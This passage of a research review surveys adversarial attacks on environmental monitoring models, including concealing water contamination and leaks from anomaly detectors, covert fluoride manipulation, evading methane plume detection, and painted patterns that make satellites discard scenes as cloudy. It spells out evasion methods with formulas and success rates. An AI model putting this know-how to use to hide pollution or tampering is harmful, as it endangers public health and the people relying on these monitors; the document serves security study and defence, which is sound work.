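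A polluter would need to change the wind speed far less than an attacker faking a hurricane. In the box model above, an extra metre per second was enough to suppress the alarm, whereas the GenCast attack added about 30. A slightly stronger breeze would also attract less attention than an extreme event, which forecasters would check against other models.

The attack would also have to work on the weather model that supplies the pollution forecast. AirMPA's tests used FuXi and ECMWF's physics-based model, not GenCast. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* describes the nearest equivalent to attacking a pollution model through its weather data, a method that alters an AI weather model's output so that a separate tropical cyclone tracker draws a false path. A pollution model would be a less direct target because it also uses emissions and earlier pollutant maps.

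An attacker could alter the weather data given to Aurora, the pollutant data or both. Hu and colleagues tested the model's chemistry, rather than its resistance to attack, by adding 5 ppb each of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide everywhere in the starting state. After 12 hours, the median forecast for ozone near the ground was 6.1 ppb lower than in the original forecast, and in some places the model predicted negative ozone concentrations, which are impossible. After three days, the median was 0.5 ppb higher. False data on one pollutant can thus affect the forecast of another for days. An operator could easily reject negative values, but Hu and colleagues also found positive values that were chemically inconsistent with one another, which are harder to notice.

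They found that Aurora's internal patterns mostly follow weather and geography, with little structure specific to chemistry. This makes its weather inputs a plausible route for an attack, but Aurora may smooth away some false data. When wildfires burned in north-western Spain in July 2022, CAMS predicted a distinct plume of carbon monoxide drifting north for two days. Aurora started from data that contained the plume, yet blurred it within 24 hours. A false plume might fade in the same way. The result also shows that the model can miss real smoke without an attack.

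*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) found that Aurora gradually removed strong random noise added to its inputs and still produced realistic weather, while such noise badly disturbed GraphCast's predictions. This is only weak evidence that Aurora would resist an attack, because the noise was random rather than chosen to mislead the model.

Researchers could test Aurora's air-pollution version directly by altering only the weather inputs, within the limits that Imgrund and colleagues used, and counting how many air quality warnings appeared or disappeared.

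## Hiding contamination and leaks from detectors in water systems

A water utility may need to know within hours whether a pipe has burst or something harmful has entered the drinking water. Forecasts of water quality are of little use for this, so researchers have built anomaly detectors. An attacker can hide an event from a detector by altering the readings it receives or by choosing an event that barely changes them.

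In most published tests, intruders tamper with pumps and valves, and the detectors mainly monitor flow, pressure and water level. Fewer tests use chemical measurements, and none appears to show an attacker hiding contamination from a detector designed to find it.

### How the detectors work

Contamination is rare, so engineers usually train these detectors on normal data alone. Some detectors predict the next reading from earlier ones. Reconstruction-based detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on normal readings, it reproduces similar readings closely but makes larger errors on unfamiliar combinations of readings.

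Both designs compare the model's output with the actual readings. A common measure is the mean squared error:

E = (1/n) · Σ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²

Here n is the number of sensors, rᵢ is the reading from sensor i, and vᵢ is the value the model produces for it. The alarm sounds when E exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real events but causes more false alarms.

Utilities add chlorine to drinking water as a disinfectant, and many contaminants react with it, so an unexplained drop in chlorine can reveal a substance that no sensor measures directly. For example, four chlorine sensors might normally read 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 milligrams per litre, and the detector might raise an alarm when the mean squared difference from these values exceeds 0.015. If contamination lowers the last two readings to 0.3 and 0.2, the error is (0 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.02, which triggers the alarm.

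If an attacker changes the third reading back to 0.5, the error falls to 0.01 and the alarm stops, although the fourth sensor still shows only half the usual chlorine. Because the detector averages the errors, an attacker can hide an event without correcting every reading. A rule that raised an alarm whenever any single sensor was far from its expected value would still catch this event. The example is simplified, because in a real autoencoder changing one reading also affects the expected values of the others.

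### Telling contamination from a drifting sensor

Chlorine sensors need frequent calibration, and an old sensor's readings can slowly drift from the true value. A detector that never adapts will eventually treat this drift as contamination, but if it adapts to every change, it may learn to accept contamination as normal.

*Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) uses two thresholds to distinguish drift from contamination. Its detector combines an autoencoder with an LSTM, the type of network used in the river study, and measures how far recent chlorine readings have moved from normal ones. The detector treats a distance between the two thresholds as drift and retrains on recent data, and it treats a larger distance as a sign of contamination.

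The team simulated contamination with arsenite, a toxic form of arsenic, in two networks, one with 32 nodes and one with 113 points where customers draw water. In each scenario, two sensors also drifted to 98% of the true value. The detectors learned from six months of normal data, then ran for six months with contamination and drift.

Each sensor had its own detector, which helped the team locate the source of the contamination. Contamination must have entered upstream of the sensors that raised an alarm, and the method assumes that it did not enter upstream of those that raised none. In the four test scenarios, the method narrowed the source to between two and five nodes.

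Each scenario had 7 to 34 missed detections and 122 to 266 false alarms. These counts seem to refer to half-hour steps, of which 960 were contaminated and about 7,700 were clean. If so, the method missed at most 3.5% of the contaminated steps and raised a false alarm in at most 3.5% of the clean ones. The false alarms are the bigger problem, because they would amount to one or two a day in a network that may go years without contamination. Li and colleagues also chose the best thresholds for each scenario by experiment, which a utility could not do before an unknown event.

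The study did not include an attacker. The tolerance for drift is a possible weakness, though, since a false reading that changed slowly enough might pass for sensor ageing and be classified as normal once the model is retrained. This would be a poisoning attack, a threat that *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines for industrial detectors.

### How many readings an attacker has to change

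The most detailed work on concealment comes from plant security. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who has already broken into a water utility's internal network. The attacker manipulates equipment, which produces abnormal readings, and then alters some of those readings before they reach an autoencoder-based detector. In the main tests, the attacker could read every sensor but change the readings from only some of them.

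The white-box attacker searched for replacement values, within each sensor's normal range, that brought the error below the threshold. The black-box attacker knew only that the detector used deep learning, and could not query it because a failed attempt might set off the alarm. This attacker recorded normal data and trained a separate autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. For comparison, the team also replayed readings from an earlier day.

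The team used two datasets. BATADAL has 43 sensor channels and 14 attacks, and comes from a simulated water network. WADI has 82 channels and 15 attacks, and comes from a small working network that researchers in Singapore built for experiments. The table shows recall, which is the share of attacked time steps that the detector flagged. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

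| Channels the attacker could change | White-box | Black-box | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| BATADAL, 20 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| BATADAL, 10 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| BATADAL, 4 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| BATADAL, 2 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| WADI, 20 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| WADI, 10 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| WADI, 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
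| WADI, 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

A white-box attacker with four channels did almost as well on WADI as one with all 82, but control of two channels barely helped on BATADAL. These tests favoured the attacker, who could choose the most useful channels. A real intruder is more likely to control whichever channels are connected to one local controller. With that restriction, the white-box attack reduced recall to 0.34 on BATADAL and 0.12 on WADI, and the black-box attack reduced it to 0.34 on BATADAL and 0.36 on WADI.

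Replay works well only when the attacker can replace nearly all the sensor readings. If half the readings are old and half are current, they contradict each other, and the detector may raise more alarms than it would without replay. Erba and colleagues put the threshold at 95% of the channels, but in their WADI results, replay increased the detector's recall when the attacker controlled between 15 and 60 channels and reduced it with 10 or fewer.

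The black-box attack also transferred to other types of detector. When the attacker controlled all 43 BATADAL channels, the attack reduced recall from 0.63 to 0.12 for an LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional network. Even when the attacker had only 5% of the normal BATADAL data, the attack reduced the original detector's recall to 0.22 on average.

The team then ran a live test in the Singapore network. The detector caught four of five unconcealed manipulations but none of those concealed with either the white-box or the black-box method. However, the attacker in this test could change every reading.

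Recall is a limited measure of concealment because it counts time steps. A recall of 0.12 could mean that every attack still caused a brief alarm, and an operator who responded to one might discover the attack.

### Attacks that stayed visible

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker the harder goal of avoiding any alarm throughout an attack. They used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant used for research. An LSTM predicted each sensor's next reading, and an alarm sounded if the accumulated error for any one sensor became too large, so the attacker could not hide a large error in an average across sensors.

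The data contained 34 attacks on the plant. The table shows how many the detector caught at first and how many of those the attacker could then hide.

| What the detector monitored | Detected | Then hidden | Average number of channels altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 flow and level sensors | 24 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 channels, including pumps and valves | 29 | 27 | 3.74 |

The attacker knew the detector completely and could predict how the plant would behave, but not the random noise in each sensor. This noise caused all three failures. The attacker had aimed to stay 5–10% below the alarm thresholds, but in these cases the margin was too small.

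Attacks that disturbed many parts of the plant were harder to hide. In the test with 12 sensors, the attacker had to alter an average of 5.63 sensors to hide an attack that had triggered alarms on six or more, compared with 1.4 for other attacks.

Zizzo and colleagues also trained a second detector with the same data and design, and tested whether the hidden attacks stayed hidden from it. With 12 sensors, 18 of the 23 attacks did, compared with 15 of the 27 with 26 channels. A utility could therefore expose some attacks by retraining its detector and keeping the new version secret, at least if the attacker had prepared them all against the old one.

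*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that both concealment studies assume the attacker can rewrite the values that field devices report. It studies attacks that change only the arrival times of network messages, so a check for altered values would not reveal them.

These results provide little evidence about hiding pollution. All the BATADAL channels measure hydraulics, such as tank levels, pressures and the state of pumps. The SWaT plant does have chemical sensors, but Zizzo and colleagues left them out because many had drifted so far between the training and test periods that normal readings looked abnormal. A contaminant in the incoming water might not change any flow or level, in which case these detectors would miss it even if no one attacked them.

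### Finding the largest leak that causes no alarm

An attacker can also avoid detection without altering the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Leakage Detectors in Water Distribution Networks* (Stahlhofen, Artelt and colleagues, 2023) divides attacks on leak detectors into false alarms and hidden events. To cause a false alarm, an attacker could manipulate sensors or change their own water use, such as by opening every tap in an industrial complex. To hide a real leak, they could interfere with the detector or place the leak where the detector is insensitive.

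The team tested the last option by searching for the place where the largest undetected leak could occur. In mathematical terms, the search has to

maximise A over all locations v and start times t

subject to D( M(A, v, t + k) ) = 0 for every k from 0 to K

A is the area of the leak. M gives the pressures that the sensors would measure k time steps after the leak began, and D is the detector's output, which is 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. K is the length of the leak, which was three hours in all the experiments. The condition requires that the detector raise no alarm at any point during the leak.

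The detector estimated the pressure at each sensor from the pressures at all the others. A large difference between the estimate and the measurement suggested a leak. The team ran the search in simulations of two standard test networks. One, based on Hanoi, has 31 junctions and one reservoir. The other, L-Town, has 782 junctions, two reservoirs and a tank.

In the Hanoi network, the team could search every location and start time, gradually increasing the leak area and discarding combinations that caused an alarm. L-Town was too large to search fully, so they used three start times and also tried genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and modify the best solutions found so far.

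In both networks, the weakest spots were close to the water sources, where the flow is high and a leak causes a smaller drop in pressure. Utilities know this and may protect those spots, so the team excluded them and searched again. In L-Town, a leak of 80 square centimetres, about the size of a round hole 10 centimetres wide, still triggered no alarm at the weakest remaining location. Some runs of the genetic algorithms found an even larger undetected leak there.

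Because the attacker alters no readings, digital signatures on the sensor data would be valid, and a search for tampered messages would find nothing. The readings would also fit the hydraulic relationships between sensors, because they record how the water actually flowed. The concealment attacks on BATADAL and SWaT had to imitate those relationships, which is why changing only a few readings could make an attack easier to detect.

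Countering this kind of hidden leak requires better measurement rather than better data security. Utilities have an advantage because they already own the hydraulic model of the network and the working detector that the search requires. They can run the same search themselves and put a sensor where the detector is weakest. Stahlhofen and colleagues recommend this but did not test how much an extra sensor would help.

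They also tested only one simple type of leak detector. The same kind of search could look for places where a contamination detector is least sensitive, if the simulation included chlorine and the substances that react with it. The results might be quite different, because contamination travels with the water, whereas a leak affects pressure in the surrounding pipes.

### A covert change to fluoride levels

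*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) is more directly about water quality, although the attacker is again an intruder at a plant. The researchers simulated the process that adds fluoride to drinking water, using a model that others had derived from measurements at a plant in Malaysia. The simulated attacker changes the fluoride level and falsifies the measurements so that the control system appears to be working normally.

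To do this, the attacker has to predict how the water will respond and remove that change from the reported measurements. Any error in the prediction remains visible:

visible change = |1 − a| × real change

Here a is the predicted change divided by the real one. If the attacker raises the level by 20% but predicts a rise of only 19%, a is 0.95 and the measurements show a rise of 1%. The detector can catch the attack only if it can distinguish that 1% from noise.

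The study compared two detectors. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a long-established method that adds up small deviations from the normal average:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

xₜ is the latest reading, μ is the normal average, and k is the deviation that the method tolerates at each step. A matching sum tracks readings below the average. If k is 0.3 and every reading is 0.5 too high, the sum grows by 0.2 each time and passes a threshold of 4 after about 20 readings. If every reading is only 0.2 too high, the sum never grows.

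PASAD (Process-Aware Stealthy Attack Detection) learns the typical pattern of a sensor's readings over time and measures how far each new stretch of readings departs from it. It can therefore respond to a change in the shape of the signal even if the average hardly moves.

Mattos and colleagues ran 10,201 simulations, combining 101 sizes of attack with 101 levels of prediction error of up to 10% in either direction. PASAD consistently detected larger attacks and larger prediction errors more easily. CUSUM was sometimes more sensitive to small prediction errors, but it was inconsistent and could miss one attack while catching a very similar one. In a second set of simulations with varying noise, PASAD was again more reliable.

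The comparison somewhat favours PASAD because CUSUM's tolerance k needs adjusting when the noise level changes, and Mattos and colleagues kept it fixed. They also set both thresholds just above the highest value in runs without an attack and used the same sequence of random noise in every simulation of the main experiment. Neither detector could therefore raise a false alarm, so the study does not show how often each would do so at a real plant. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not explain PASAD's advantage, and they suggest using game theory to study how attackers and detectors adapt to each other.

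The simulated process had only one measured quantity, so it could not show another weakness of PASAD. According to *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020), PASAD analyses each sensor separately and does not check whether different sensors agree. A false fluoride reading would therefore only need to look plausible on its own. Erba and Tippenhauer attacked four published detectors for industrial plants and fooled three of them with simple false signals, in some cases just a constant value.

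The attack also becomes harder outside a simulation. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (Mattos, Sobreira and colleagues, 2026) reports that when members of the same group tried a covert attack on a real electric motor, both PASAD and CUSUM detected the trace it left.

Known attacks on water utilities have been much cruder. Mattos and colleagues collected 30 incidents from the past 11 years and found that none contaminated the water supply, largely because operators could switch to manual control. In 2025, intruders at a Norwegian dam tried to enter a setting of 999%, which was easy to notice. The record may be incomplete, since a covert attack that succeeded would not appear in it.

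### Tests with water-quality readings

Research on these attacks has lacked public data that combine water chemistry with labelled attacks. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) is a first attempt to provide such data. Its dataset includes a simulated network with six water-quality variables, among them chlorine, acidity, turbidity and dissolved oxygen. It also contains eight hours of readings from real sensors, along with labelled attacks and ordinary sensor faults.

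The paper is most useful as a warning about how researchers test detectors. Readings taken a second or two apart are almost identical, so if researchers split them at random into training and test data, a model can score well by recognising near-copies. In one test, a model that rated water quality had an average F1 score of 0.976 with a random split. When it was trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones, as in real use, the score fell to 0.341.

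Neji and colleagues used the stricter, chronological split to test how well standard models recognise attacks. No model did better than a baseline that labelled all the test data "normal". This baseline was correct for 87% of the data, but its average F1 score was only 0.465 because it detected no attacks. Two of the trained models, a random forest and XGBoost, also labelled all the data "normal".

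The team then removed one type of attack from the training data and tested whether a model could still recognise it. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks an attacked stretch of data as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for the random forest and for an isolation forest, which looks for unusual data without learning from any attacks.

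| Attack missing from training | Random forest | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| False values | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| False values kept within the normal range | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Slow drift | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Frozen or missing readings | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Both models recognised obvious false values well but did little or no better than guessing when the values stayed within the normal range or came from a replay. This fits the concealment studies, but the evidence is limited. Each of the two kinds of false values occurred in only one stretch of data. In the chronological test, the only attacks were replays, and the training data contained only 18 examples of them.

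Neji and colleagues applied the chlorine and turbidity attacks to separate signals that varied randomly around a constant level, so these attacks also did not use the simulated chemistry. In a real network, a false chlorine reading might contradict readings from the next sensor along the pipe, as the partial replays did in BATADAL. The separate signals were not linked in this way, so a detector had less chance of exposing the attack than it would in practice.

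Researchers cannot yet use the dataset to test whether a model detects pollution, with or without an attacker. Its quality scale has three classes, but every rated sample was "Very Good", including those from a two-hour period when the simulation raised chlorine to the top of the acceptable range.

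## Deceiving models that look for smoke, plumes and spills in images

Satellites and cameras can find pollution where nobody has installed a sensor. To mislead them, an attacker has to change the scene in front of the lens or alter the image afterwards. Researchers have tried this on detectors of clouds, smoke and cars. None of those experiments involved a methane detector, but the formula behind most methane detection is public and shows what an attacker would have to change.

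### How satellites find methane

Methane absorbs infrared light, weakly at wavelengths of 1,650–1,700 nanometres and more strongly at 2,100–2,440. An imaging spectrometer measures the sunlight reflected from the ground in many narrow bands of wavelengths, or channels. EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, has 285 channels, and each of its pixels covers a patch of ground 60 metres across. If there is a methane plume above that patch, the pixel is slightly darker than usual in the channels where methane absorbs light.

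A matched filter turns these differences into a score for each pixel. Balasus and Cusworth (2026), in *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production*, give it as

α̂ = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ t / (tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t)

Here x is the list of brightness values for one pixel, and μ is the average list for the background. The target t is the change in brightness that one unit of gas would cause, which depends on μ and the gas's absorption spectrum. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the channels vary together across the background. The result, α̂, estimates how much extra gas is above the pixel. Balasus and Cusworth applied the filter to nitrous oxide and estimated that three chemical plants in China emit 0.68 million tonnes of this greenhouse gas a year. Using the filter for methane requires changing only t.

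Suppose an instrument has two channels, both with an average brightness of 100, and one unit of methane darkens only the second channel, by 1. Each channel has a variance of 100, and their covariance is 99, because ground that is dark in one channel is nearly always dark in the other. The formula then becomes

α̂ = 0.99 × d₁ − d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the pixel's differences from the average. A dark rock that lowers both channels by 10 scores only 0.1. A plume that lowers just the second channel by 3 scores 3.

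Some minerals also absorb light in the same channels as a gas, so the filter produces many false detections. A neural network therefore looks for plume shapes in the map of scores. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the UN's methane alert system uses. Combining several networks reduced false detections by over 74% compared with an earlier model. In eleven months, the system processed 25,024 scenes and helped analysts verify 2,851 leaks.

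*Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that also checks the spectrum. It compares the light inside each outlined plume with light from similar ground just outside it, then measures how closely the ratio matches methane's known absorption. In a test on 3,175 EMIT scenes, every larger outline with a fit error below 0.3 was a real methane source. The system sent 46 alerts in the first three months of 2026, and analysts judged 43 of them correct.

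Achieving this accuracy means missing weaker plumes. In *Towards Methane Detection On Board Satellites*, Chen, Lamdouar and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network with a common version of the matched filter. They divided EMIT images into small tiles and tested whether each method recognised the tiles that contained methane. They counted a plume as strong if it reached 900 parts per million metres, equivalent to an extra 9 parts per million through a layer of air 100 metres thick.

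| Method | Tiles with methane found | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matched filter, all plumes | 94% | 53% |
| Neural network, all plumes | 56% | 96% |
| Matched filter, strong plumes | 95% | 40% |
| Neural network, strong plumes | 83% | 95% |

The network missed 44% of the tiles with methane even though nobody was trying to deceive it. A polluter might therefore only need to make a plume look weaker to avoid detection.

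### What an attacker would have to change

The matched filter's score is a weighted sum, so small deliberate changes add up as they did in the 24-reading forecaster. In the two-channel example, an attacker who can alter each value by 1 would lower the first channel and raise the second, reducing the score by 1.99. Brightening both channels by 1 would change the score by only 0.01. The attacker would have white-box knowledge of the 2026 system, because Růžička and colleagues published its code and the networks' parameters. But this attack requires access to the image data before the system processes them, which a factory operator is unlikely to have.

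Changing the ground is more realistic, but hard to do precisely. To cancel the methane signal, the surface beneath the plume would have to be brighter only in the channels that methane darkens, and by the right amounts. A plume a kilometre long and 300 metres wide covers 0.3 square kilometres, and a change in wind direction would carry it away from the treated ground.

Darkening the ground might work better. The filter's target assumes ground of average brightness, but dark ground reflects less light for the methane to absorb. In the example, a plume that absorbs 3% of the light in the second channel lowers it by 3 over average ground. Over ground half as bright, the drop is only 1.5, so the plume adds half as much to the score. Růžička and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is less sensitive over dark surfaces. Their spectrum check largely corrects for brightness because it uses a ratio,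 but it examines only plumes that the network has already outlined. Dark ground might therefore hide a moderate leak from the network, though probably not a very large one.

An attacker could also try to raise the background level. *A Fast Methane Detection Pipeline on Board Satellites* (2026) notes that the filter works less well if the data that define the background contain methane. Many systems calculate the background separately for each column of the image. If a tenth of the pixels in a column had a plume as strong as the one in the example, the score would fall only from 3 to 2.7. A column in an EMIT scene is about 75 kilometres long, so the attacker would have to spread methane over more than 7 kilometres for this small gain. Balasus and Cusworth reduce the problem by running the filter twice, leaving the highest-scoring pixels out of the background the second time.

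To cause a false alarm, an attacker would need a material with a spectrum similar to methane's, arranged in the shape of a plume. The spectrum check would probably reject an imperfect imitation. Releasing real methane beside a rival's plant would be simpler. The detection would be correct, but investigators might blame the wrong company.

Analysts lose time even to false alarms they reject. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, rejecting a plausible false alarm took about 10 minutes on average, so rejecting 50 a day would take more than eight hours.

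An attacker could also target the analysts, who check the visible image for a source on the ground. They are likely to reject an apparent plume in a wilderness area with no visible infrastructure, although a new pipeline might be the cause. When Růžička and colleagues searched two years of EMIT data, they confirmed 157 methane plumes that human reviewers had not marked. Disguising the equipment might therefore protect a polluter better than disguising the gas.

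Some networks also use the visible image directly. Quintero, Acevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Methane-Plume Segmentation from Hyperspectral Satellite Imagery via Multimodal Deep Learning*, extract features from the visible image and multiply them by 0.5 + G. A second part of the network calculates G, a number between 0 and 1, from the methane map, so the visible features keep at least half their strength even where the map shows no methane. This design improves accuracy on ordinary scenes, but it might also let someone influence the result by changing how a site looks. Quintero and colleagues did not test this possibility.

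### Making clear ground look cloudy

An attacker might be able to conceal a plume by making the satellite reject the whole scene. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time, and some satellites use a neural network to avoid sending cloudy images to the ground. Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, attacked a copy of the detector designed for PhiSat-1, a small European Space Agency satellite. The detector uses two channels in or near the blue part of the spectrum and one in the near infrared. The team trained their copy to label a scene cloudy if clouds covered more than 70% of the scene, and it was right about 95% of the time.

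The attack adds a painted pattern to the ground. Du and colleagues measured how 80 exterior paints reflect sunlight, then searched for a pattern that would make the detector report clouds, using only colours that someone could mix from those paints. The search minimised

L = Ψ + αΦ + βΩ

Ψ is low when the detector is confident that the scene is cloudy. Φ is low when each colour is close to one of the real paints, and Ω is low when the pattern looks like the surrounding land in visible light. The weights α and β set the importance of Φ and Ω. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector.

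The team digitally inserted each pattern into 400 clear scenes that they had not used to design it. The detector had labelled all 400 correctly before the attack.

| Pattern | Clear scenes labelled cloudy |
|---|---|
| Any colours | 97% |
| Mixtures of real paints | 88% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 81% |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 72% |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 63% |

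Camouflage weakened the attack, probably in part because the detector uses blue light, which people can also see. Changing the blue channel to imitate clouds can therefore make the pattern more visible. The attacker can alter the near infrared more freely, because people cannot see changes there.

The pattern covered less than 4% of the scene but measured 2 by 2 kilometres. Splitting it into four smaller squares with the same total area reduced the success rate from 81% to 38% when the squares were close together and to 13% when they were spread out. Du and colleagues did not build the pattern. Few polluters could paint four square kilometres without anyone noticing, although the paper points out that solar farms and airports can be larger.

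They also tested three changes to the detector and designed new patterns to attack each version. Doubling its size had little effect, as attacks still succeeded 62% and 75% of the time for two different designs. Using all 13 of the satellite's channels instead of three reduced the success rate to 4%, with only a slight loss of accuracy on ordinary scenes. They suggest that a pattern cannot easily imitate clouds in so many channels at once. This is good evidence for the defence because the attacker had full knowledge of the new detector, but the attack was limited to the same pattern size and search method.

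### If the satellite discards the scene

PhiSat-1 is designed to transmit only scenes labelled clear. If the attack succeeded on such a satellite, the scene's data would be lost, so nobody could apply a matched filter to it or search it for plumes. Any pollution in an area of about 100 square kilometres would go undetected. An oil spill, an algal bloom or newly cleared forest in the same scene would also be missed, even if the attacker had no interest in hiding it.

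A missing scene would not look suspicious by itself. Suppose a satellite passes over a leaking site 60 times a year and the sky is clear on 20 of those passes. If the pattern works 81% of the time, about four clear scenes still reach the ground, so a permanent leak would probably be discovered eventually. A leak that lasted two months might appear in only three clear scenes, and the chance of losing all three would be about 53%. This calculation assumes that each pass is independent, but a pattern at a fixed site might work on nearly every pass or on almost none.

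The risk is smaller when the original data are kept. Růžička and colleagues searched only EMIT scenes with less than 50% cloud cover, about a quarter of the archive. If a false cloud had excluded a scene, someone could still have examined it later.

Detecting methane on board satellites would create a similar risk. *A Fast Methane Detection Pipeline on Board Satellites* combines a faster matched filter with a neural network that can run on a satellite's low-power processor. Chen and colleagues propose that one satellite look for signs of methane and a second map any plume it finds, so the second would not map a plume that the first missed. On images without geometric correction, which is how the data would arrive on board, their network found only 49% of the tiles with methane and 72% of those with strong plumes.

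An operator could reduce these risks by sending a random sample of rejected scenes, or small copies of all of them, to the ground. A site that the satellite repeatedly labelled cloudy on sunny days would then stand out.

### What survives changes of light, angle and season

The cloud attack was purely digital, whereas a physical pattern has to work in changing light and from different angles. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patterns to hide cars from a detector trained on aerial images. They put some on car roofs and others on the ground around the cars. They filmed three cars from a balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres.

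The detector gives each car a confidence score. In the street below the balcony, roof patterns reduced the average score to 20–34% of its original value. They worked in sun and shade, and when the car was moving. Results varied more in the car park, where the score fell to 21% for a blue car in the shade, but only to 51% for a grey car and 75% for a white one, both in the sun.

The patterns around the car worked better than those on the roof in simulations but worse in the outdoor tests, with scores of 43% and 75% of the original. This is a reason to be cautious about the cloud attack's success rates, which come only from simulations.

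In the street scene, digitally simulated rain, snow, fog and autumn leaves reduced the roof pattern's effect on the score from 71% to 62%. A random pattern reduced the score by about 30% with or without bad weather, so some of the effect came from just covering part of the car. Patterns designed with weather in mind did worse than the others, even in simulated bad weather.

These tests provide little evidence about attacks on satellites with large pixels. The roof pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, while an EMIT pixel is 60 metres across. The instrument would blend the whole pattern and much of the surrounding ground into one value per channel. An attacker would need details at least as large as a pixel, which is why the cloud attack required such a huge pattern.

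Satellites also photograph the same place repeatedly, so a pattern that works in one image may fail in the next. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, studied this using 66 places photographed at least eight times. They digitally added a square patch to images of each place and tried to make a classifier report a chosen type of land use, such as a park or a hospital.

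| Side of patch | Designed from one image | Designed from four images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 metres | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 metres | 19.2% | 53.1% |

The percentages measure how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer. The largest patch caused an error of any kind in 67.3% of images when the team designed it from four views. Knowing how a place looks on several dates evidently helps an attacker. However, the results appear to include the images used to design the patches, which could be half the images for a place with only eight. The success rate on new images may therefore be considerably lower.

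Czaja and colleagues also excluded images with the sun below 60 degrees, a strongly tilted view or more than 20% cloud cover, so the test included some changes in vegetation but hardly any low winter light. One patch fooled the classifier in one image of a helipad but failed in another that looked almost the same.

Repeated satellite passes help the defender if the pollution continues. If an attack worked 53.1% of the time and the result of each pass were independent, the chance of hiding a plume on eight passes in a row would be about 0.6%. Analysts in the UN system also compare earlier and later images from several instruments, which makes a lasting deception even harder. The advantage disappears if the emissions are brief, or if an operator times them to avoid the satellite.

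A detector that performs well in bad weather can still be vulnerable to attack. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) ranked models for analysing aerial and satellite images under both conditions. Two versions of the YOLO object detector ranked first and second in simulated fog, rain and snow, but neither was in the top five when an attacker placed patches outside the objects. In a separate test of models that classify whole images, one digital attack reduced every model's accuracy to less than 0.05%.

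Mei and colleagues also explain that such digital attacks rarely work in the physical world because they spread faint changes over the whole image, and a camera cannot pick up changes that small from a real scene. An attacker without access to the image file therefore needs a strong, visible change in a limited area, like the patterns on the cars.

### Cameras that watch for wildfire smoke

Cameras on hills and towers can detect wildfire smoke early, but distant smoke looks small and much like cloud. *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models* (Ide and Yang, 2024) tests how easily noise and false clouds cause errors in the models that analyse these images. Its method, WARP, does not require knowledge of a model's parameters. It changes an image in a fixed way and compares the model's output before and after, so it can test very different models in the same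 way.

Ide and Yang used it on two detectors fast enough for live video. YOLOv8n is a convolutional network, which builds its analysis from small neighbouring areas of the image. RT-DETR-l is partly a transformer, which can also relate distant parts of the image to each other. They trained both on about 2,700 images and tested them on 1,661 others, all of which contained smoke.

In the noise test, they changed the whole image according to

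x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr

Here x is the original image, r is random noise, σ is the standard deviation of the image's values, and a is the noise level. At a = 0.21, RT-DETR-l's accuracy score fell by 87% and YOLOv8n's by 51%. The score measures how well the boxes a model draws around smoke match those drawn by people, so a large drop does not necessarily mean the model missed the fire.

In the example images, YOLOv8n no longer detected smoke unless it was clearly white, which could delay a warning. RT-DETR-l marked empty sky as smoke, in one case with a confidence of 0.59, which would be a false alarm.

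Ide and Yang say that the noise was barely visible at this level and looked mostly like dimming. That is partly because the formula also darkens the image, to 79% of its original brightness at a = 0.21. The test doesn't separate the damage caused by the noise from that caused by the darkening. The team also didn't optimise the noise to deceive the models, so the result is more like the effect of a dirty lens or a poor connection than a deliberate attack.

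In the second test, the team added a small picture of a cloud, 25 pixels wide, at each of 625 positions in every image. The cloud almost never hid smoke that a model had already detected. YOLOv8n had detected smoke in 1,496 images, which gave about 935,000 trials. According to the paper's figures, the cloud removed the detection in nine of them. It never removed a detection by RT-DETR-l.

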